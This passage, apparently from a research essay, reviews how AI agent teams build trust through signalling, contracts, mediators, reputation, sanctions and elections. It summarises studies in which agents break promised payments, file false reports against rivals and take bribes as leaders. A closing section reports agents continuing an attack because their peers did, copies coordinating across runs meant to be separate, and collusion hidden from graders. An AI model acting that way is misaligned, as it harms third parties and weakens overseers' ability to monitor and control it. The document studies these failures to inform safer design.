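|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 1 | 2 |
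| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | −1 | −1 |

Two agents, each benign or hostile, play twice, and a number α multiplies the first round's payoffs to set its stakes. Let *t* be the probability that a partner is benign. In a single round, a benign player should cooperate only if *t* is at least one half, but a second round can make cooperation worthwhile at lower values of *t*. Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round, hostile ones defect, and benign players cooperate in the second round only if both cooperated in the first. A benign player then expects *t*(2α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α from cooperating in the first round and *t*α from defecting, so it should cooperate if α is at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). A hostile player expects 2*t*α from defecting in the first round and *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α from pretending to be benign, so it has no reason to pretend if α is at least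 2*t*.

If *t* is 20 per cent, α must be between 0.4 and about 0.67. A first job worth half as much as the main one would therefore reveal whether a player is hostile or benign. If the first job were worth only a tenth as much, a hostile player would behave well and wait for the main one. If it were worth as much as the main one, a benign player would be too afraid to cooperate.

Kydd concluded that peaceful states can always find a suitable signal, however much they mistrust each other at first. Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players recognised each other best when the first stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, and many benign pairs still failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder. This may be partly because the range of suitable stakes narrows as trust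 falls. At 10 per cent trust, α must be between 0.2 and 0.25, which leaves little room for error in choosing the first job.

A team could apply this to the expelled robot by first relying on it above a shallow drop, where a wrong report would do moderate damage. With machines, however, the operator usually bears the cost of a signal. Accepting unpaid work is evidence about the operator's plans, but not about a bad habit that its robot picked up in training.

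### Apologies and promises

Trustworthy and exploitative language-model agents can both write a moving apology or a promise to do better in seconds, so these statements don't show which kind of agent wrote them.

The actions that accompany an apology can be more useful than the apology itself. An agent can repair the damage, give up the access that made it possible, or explain what went wrong in a way that others can check. When the agents in the migration experiment made peace, removing their malicious programs was better evidence of good faith than apologizing.

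People respond to words alone, but how they respond depends on the kind of failure. In experiments that Kim and colleagues published in 2004, participants judged a job applicant accused of mishandling a client's accounts. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but the reverse was true when it was about integrity. People seem to forgive a capable person for one mistake but take one dishonest act as a sign of character, so admitting to it does lasting harm.

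Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied how trust recovers in a repeated game in which people passed money to a partner. Trust recovered after selfish behaviour if the partner then behaved well for several rounds, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also lied, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a run of good behaviour.

A team of machines shouldn't copy all the ways people repair trust. If denials restore trust after dishonesty, guilty agents have the most to gain from them, so the team should check logs or sensor readings instead. Machines can also change in ways that people can't. A software update might fix a robot's fault overnight or introduce a new one, so its earlier record, good or bad, becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave now.

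Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, built slow recovery into a mathematical model of firms that both cooperate and compete. With the model's typical settings, trust falls about three times as fast after a violation as it rises after cooperation, and past violations limit how far it can recover. The model matched 49 of 60 points in the documented history of the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan. But Pant and Yu assumed this imbalance, so the model doesn't establish that agents should have it. An agent that reacts three times as strongly to bad news as to good news will abandon many honest partners where accidents are common.

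### Binding contracts

A refundable deposit burdens an honest agent less than unpaid work does, because the agent gets the deposit back. If an exploitative agent would gain 6 by betraying the team and the team catches half of all betrayals, a deposit of more than 12 makes betrayal unprofitable on average. The agents must trust whoever holds the deposit, but they need less trust in each other.

Contracts can also remove the temptation to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two agents facing the first section's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 could sign a contract under which a lone defector automatically pays its partner 3.

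| With the contract | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even in a single round. Any payment above 2 has this effect.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested whether language-model agents can write useful contracts for themselves. Two copies of a model moved across a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One had mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. An agent scored 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip it had left. The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises.

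Across six models, agents failed to make 32 per cent of these promised payments on average. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some failures may have been honest, because an agent could run out of chips before its partner reached the square.

In some games, the agents could first negotiate a contract about which squares each would pay for. One version turned the agreement into a short piece of code, which both agents had to approve. The code then made the payments automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay scored zero. In the other version, a separate model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with the contract in code and 46 per cent with the contract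 in ordinary language.

Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed four, so they had to arrange the remaining payments during the game. Agents with a contract in code proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game, compared with 1.4 for agents with a contract in ordinary language. When agents with ordinary-language contracts rejected a proposal, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, even though it didn't cover enough squares to reach the goal. The vague agreement seems to have made them feel safer than they were.

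Contracts also reflected bargaining power, though not always as expected. On boards where only one agent needed help, the coded contract raised that agent's score by 68 per cent, while the stronger agent made no significant gain. In another version, agents could promise each other part of their final score, and 39 per cent of these contracts on the uneven boards gave points to only one side. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board, and the models are now old, so the comparison between coded and ordinary-language contracts is more informative than the exact rates.

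### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that announces a plan and acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it. In a prisoner's dilemma between agents A and B, the mediator could promise to cooperate on behalf of both if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B acts for itself, delegating leaves A no worse off, because the mediator defects, which is A's best move. The agents don't have to trust each other as long as they trust the mediator to follow its plan.

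*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, the models proposed the terms and voted on them.

The scores in the table run from 0, the payoff when all defect, to 1, the payoff when all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

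| Device | Average score, equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their own records visible | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with their past partners' records visible too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be a stable outcome under all of these devices if agents can see enough of the past and are likely enough to play further rounds. Universal defection also remains stable, so none of the devices guarantees cooperation. The differences in the middle column therefore depend largely on how well the models used each device.

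The weaker models account for much of the gap between the two columns. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that the group had chosen. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best choice but picked at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Contracts needed less skill from most agents, because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. Even so, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B struggled in a stag hunt with contracts, where a simple agreement to hunt stag would have been enough.

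The gains were also uneven across models. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. An agent that bargains badly can lose out even when a contract makes its group better off.

### Reputation as an incentive

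An agent's record helps others predict its behaviour, but it can also change that behaviour if a bad reputation would reduce the agent's future payoffs. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the same partner again and a 90 per cent chance of meeting any partner at all. With the usual payoffs and permanent retaliation, cooperation is worthwhile only if the chance of facing retaliation is at least 50 per cent. The agent should therefore defect if only its current partner will remember, but cooperate if everyone can see its record and will refuse to cooperate with a defector.

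*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some told to favour the group and others to favour themselves. After each meeting, an agent wrote a description of its partner, gave it a score from −1 to 1, and updated a description of its own reputation. It could then keep or cut its link to the partner and pass on gossip. The table shows average rates of cooperation over the last five rounds. In the investment game, cooperating meant going through with an investment on agreed terms.

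| Setting | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because it contained few warnings about whom to avoid. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of it was praise, which can help an agent learn whom to seek out.

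These results look very different from the scores of 0.32 and 0.23 in *CoopEval*. One likely reason is that Ren and colleagues' agents could choose their partners. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off defectors, so agents with bad reputations lost partners. Tewolde and colleagues assigned new partners at random every round, so agents could punish a defector only by defecting too. That punishment also goes on the record, where it can look like selfishness. The models cooperated even less when they could see past partners' records, although this information should help them tell punishment from selfishness. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history.

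The instructions differed as well. Some of Ren and colleagues' agents were inclined to help the group from the start, and asking every agent to reflect on its reputation may itself have encouraged good behaviour. An experiment that varied only the freedom to choose partners would show how much that freedom matters.

Reputation has another weakness when the agents are software, because an operator can shut down an agent with a bad record and start a copy under a new name. Attaching the record to the operator would make this harder. Without that, the team has to be cautious with all newcomers, including honest ones.

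### Sanctions and false accusations

A team has to find out who broke its rules before it can punish them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report one another in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbot services, and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each group were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. At first, a single report removed an agent permanently.

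The bad agents broke the rules more often, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed false reports against their competitors. In those settings, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the specially trained bad agents mostly reported truthfully. Ye and Steinhardt suggest they did so out of self-interest, because a competitor that overfishes harms everyone on the lake, whereas an agent competing for customers benefits from removing any rival. Other bad agents, instructed to win at all costs, filed many false reports in the fishery too.

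Removing agents after one report would be dangerous even if no agent acted maliciously. Suppose 16 agents interact for 15 rounds, and in each round every agent has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting any given peer. If nobody leaves early, an honest agent has only about a 10 per cent chance of finishing without a false report against it.

Ye and Steinhardt's remedy was to judge the accuser as well as the accused. Their best system tracks each agent's reliability over time and penalises each repeated false report more heavily. It removed half as many good agents as the simple rule while catching the same share of bad ones, though no design was best in every setting. The researchers could also check reports against a separate model's verdict on who had broken the rules, which a real team may not be able to do.

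### Elected leaders

Giving one member the job of proposing rules can make it much easier for a group to coordinate. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a shared fishery based on GovSim. Before each of six rounds of fishing, candidates published policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group but didn't bind it. The winner also saw everyone's true catch and reported on it.

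Across three models from 2025 or earlier, groups with elected leaders caught 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders and lasted 129 per cent longer. On average, they also caught 17 per cent more than groups with fixed leaders and lasted 35 per cent longer. The next table gives results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Average total catch | Runs that lasted six rounds |
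|---|---|---|
| Elected | 179 | 63% |
| Fixed leader who cares about the group | 221 | 90% |
| Fixed leader who wants to beat the others | 101 | 0% |
| None | 118 | 0% |

Groups did better with a good permanent leader than with an elected one, but worse with a bad permanent leader than with none. Elections are therefore most useful when nobody knows in advance which candidates are good. Their success also depends on who the candidates are. When the agents had permission to deceive and the candidates leaned towards self-interest, only 10 per cent of the GPT-4o groups with elections lasted all six rounds.

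Leadership may not be the only reason the elected groups did better. Half the agents in these groups were candidates, and the researchers had told many of them to value the group's welfare. Those candidates took small catches, which would help the lake whoever was in charge. A fairer comparison would put the same mix of agents in a group without elections. Catches in the elected groups were also less equal than under a fixed leader who cared about the group, because selfish candidates took more and altruistic ones took very little.

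### When openness backfires

Baltaji and Varshney tested whether making a leader's decisions public protects against favouritism. Groups of five GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 agents played their public goods game, in which a leader can fine members and take bribes. Each agent received 10 points a round for 15 rounds.

Luna leaders were open to bribes. When told to maximise only their own earnings, they fined free riders an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if the free rider had offered them a payment. Telling leaders to put the group's earnings first reduced the fines overall but didn't remove the favouritism. Haiku agents rarely offered bribes, but their leaders often imposed fines that did more harm than good.

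The researchers then replaced one member with a program that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point each round. The table shows the whole group's average earnings per round, with and without a public record of contributions, offers and fines. A group in which nobody contributed and nobody paid a fine would earn 50.

| Model and leader's instructions | Record hidden | Record public |
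|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, own and group earnings | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group earnings first | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group earnings first | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Earnings fell in every row, although the fall in the third could be due to chance. With Luna, the other members saw from the public record that bribery worked, and they raised their offers from a very low level to between nine and 16 times as much. Haiku members almost never copied the bribes. They seem to have contributed less simply because they saw another member contributing nothing, even when the leader fined that member.

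Without the scripted free rider, openness made little difference in four of the six cases. In the other two, it led Luna groups whose leaders cared only about themselves to earn 7 per cent less, and Haiku groups whose leaders put the group first to earn 9 per cent more.

The members could see a corrupt leader but had no way to replace it. Baltaji and Varshney cite another study, in which leaders faced elections and publishing the results held them to their promises. Openness may work better when observers can act on what they see. Publishing only the leader's decisions might also have done less harm, but this experiment can't show that because its groups saw contributions, bribes and fines all at once.

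### Programs that read each other

Software agents have one means of commitment that people lack, because they can show each other their code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both submit the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect" in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player changes its program, the other program defects, and the player that changed gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing, so they can cooperate in a single round without a contract or a reputation.

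Requiring two programs to be identical is fragile, because an extra space in one would make both defect. A more flexible program can look for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, so the two need not match. Language models are much harder to inspect. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, often with some randomness, and reading those numbers doesn't reveal what an agent will do. An agent also has to be sure that the code it read is the code the other agent is running.

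A more practical version would have each language model write a short program that makes the decision for it. The others could then read the program without having to understand the model. Tewolde and colleagues list such open-source play as future work, so *CoopEval* doesn't compare it with contracts or mediators.

### Norms for hazardous work

Most teams won't have a contract for every situation, so they also need habits that limit the damage from a misunderstanding. Three proposals fit the failures described in earlier sections: announcing an action before changing anything shared, taking reversible steps first, and stopping to ask a human when orders conflict.

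Announcing a change before making it gives other agents a chance to object and an innocent explanation for what they are about to see. In the stag hunt experiments, a one-word message was often enough to make joint action possible. Announcements can be false, but an agent that announces one thing and does another leaves evidence of it. The norm works best if the agent waits for a reply, because others have no time to object to a change announced a second before it happens.

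A reversible step can do less expected harm than either ignoring a suspicious peer or locking it out. In the example with the overwritten files, locking out a harmless peer did 10 units of harm and leaving a hostile one free did 40. Suppose an agent can instead pause the peer's access for a few minutes, doing 2 units of harm, and find out in that time what the peer is doing. The pause is better than doing nothing if the probability of hostility is above 5 per cent, and better than a lasting lockout if it is below 80 per cent. An agent that put the probability at 31 per cent, and would otherwise have had to lock the peer out, could therefore pause its access instead. The range of probabilities that favours a pause shrinks if the peer might lie or if the pause does serious damage.

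Of the three options, only asking a human can settle whose orders should take priority, but work stops until someone replies. In a fire or a fast-moving cyberattack, nobody may reply in time, so the team needs to choose a safe default beforehand, such as staying outside the building.

The evidence for these norms is mostly indirect. Researchers have tested messages in games. The truces in the migration experiment often included a request for human help, but the agents chose whether to ask. The case for reversible steps rests on calculations like the one above. Researchers could test the norms directly by repeating the migration experiment, assigning each norm to some groups at random, and counting the lost work and unfulfilled orders.

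Writing a norm into agents' instructions may not be enough to make them follow it. Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents were given the rules but broke them, and asking agents to respect existing work helped little in the tests where tasks competed. For hazardous actions, it would be safer to build the norm into the software, so that an agent can't delete a shared file until others have had time to object.

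### The risk of collusion

The mechanisms that help agents keep their promises to each other also help them keep promises that harm others. Two firms that share a market are in a prisoner's dilemma when each could undercut the other. The contract described above, under which a lone defector pays its partner 3, would make it best for both to keep prices high, at their customers' expense. A mediator could set the cartel's prices, and a reputation system could record which firms had undercut them. Tewolde and colleagues warn of this risk and advise caution in using their results.

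Collusion has already occurred without any of these devices. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face justified continuing the attack by noting that its peers were doing it. Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs that were supposed to be separate. Some copies used accounts that others had created.

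Training for cooperation may be part of the cause. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important role in making them defer to their peers. Training agents to compete may instead teach them to exploit others or seek power over them. Anderson also doubts that adding a language model to grade agents for bad behaviour would solve the problem. If collusion still earns rewards, training can teach agents to hide it from the grader.

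Openness is an uncertain safeguard against collusion. Baltaji and Varshney cite one study in which monitoring agents failed to flag collusion in public channels, and another in which cheating spread through a shared channel but honest agents also used the channel to detect it and organise against it. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another developer. Operators can also limit which agents can make binding agreements, and with whom. Rescue robots from different companies need to agree on who lifts which slab, but they don't need a private channel to set prices.
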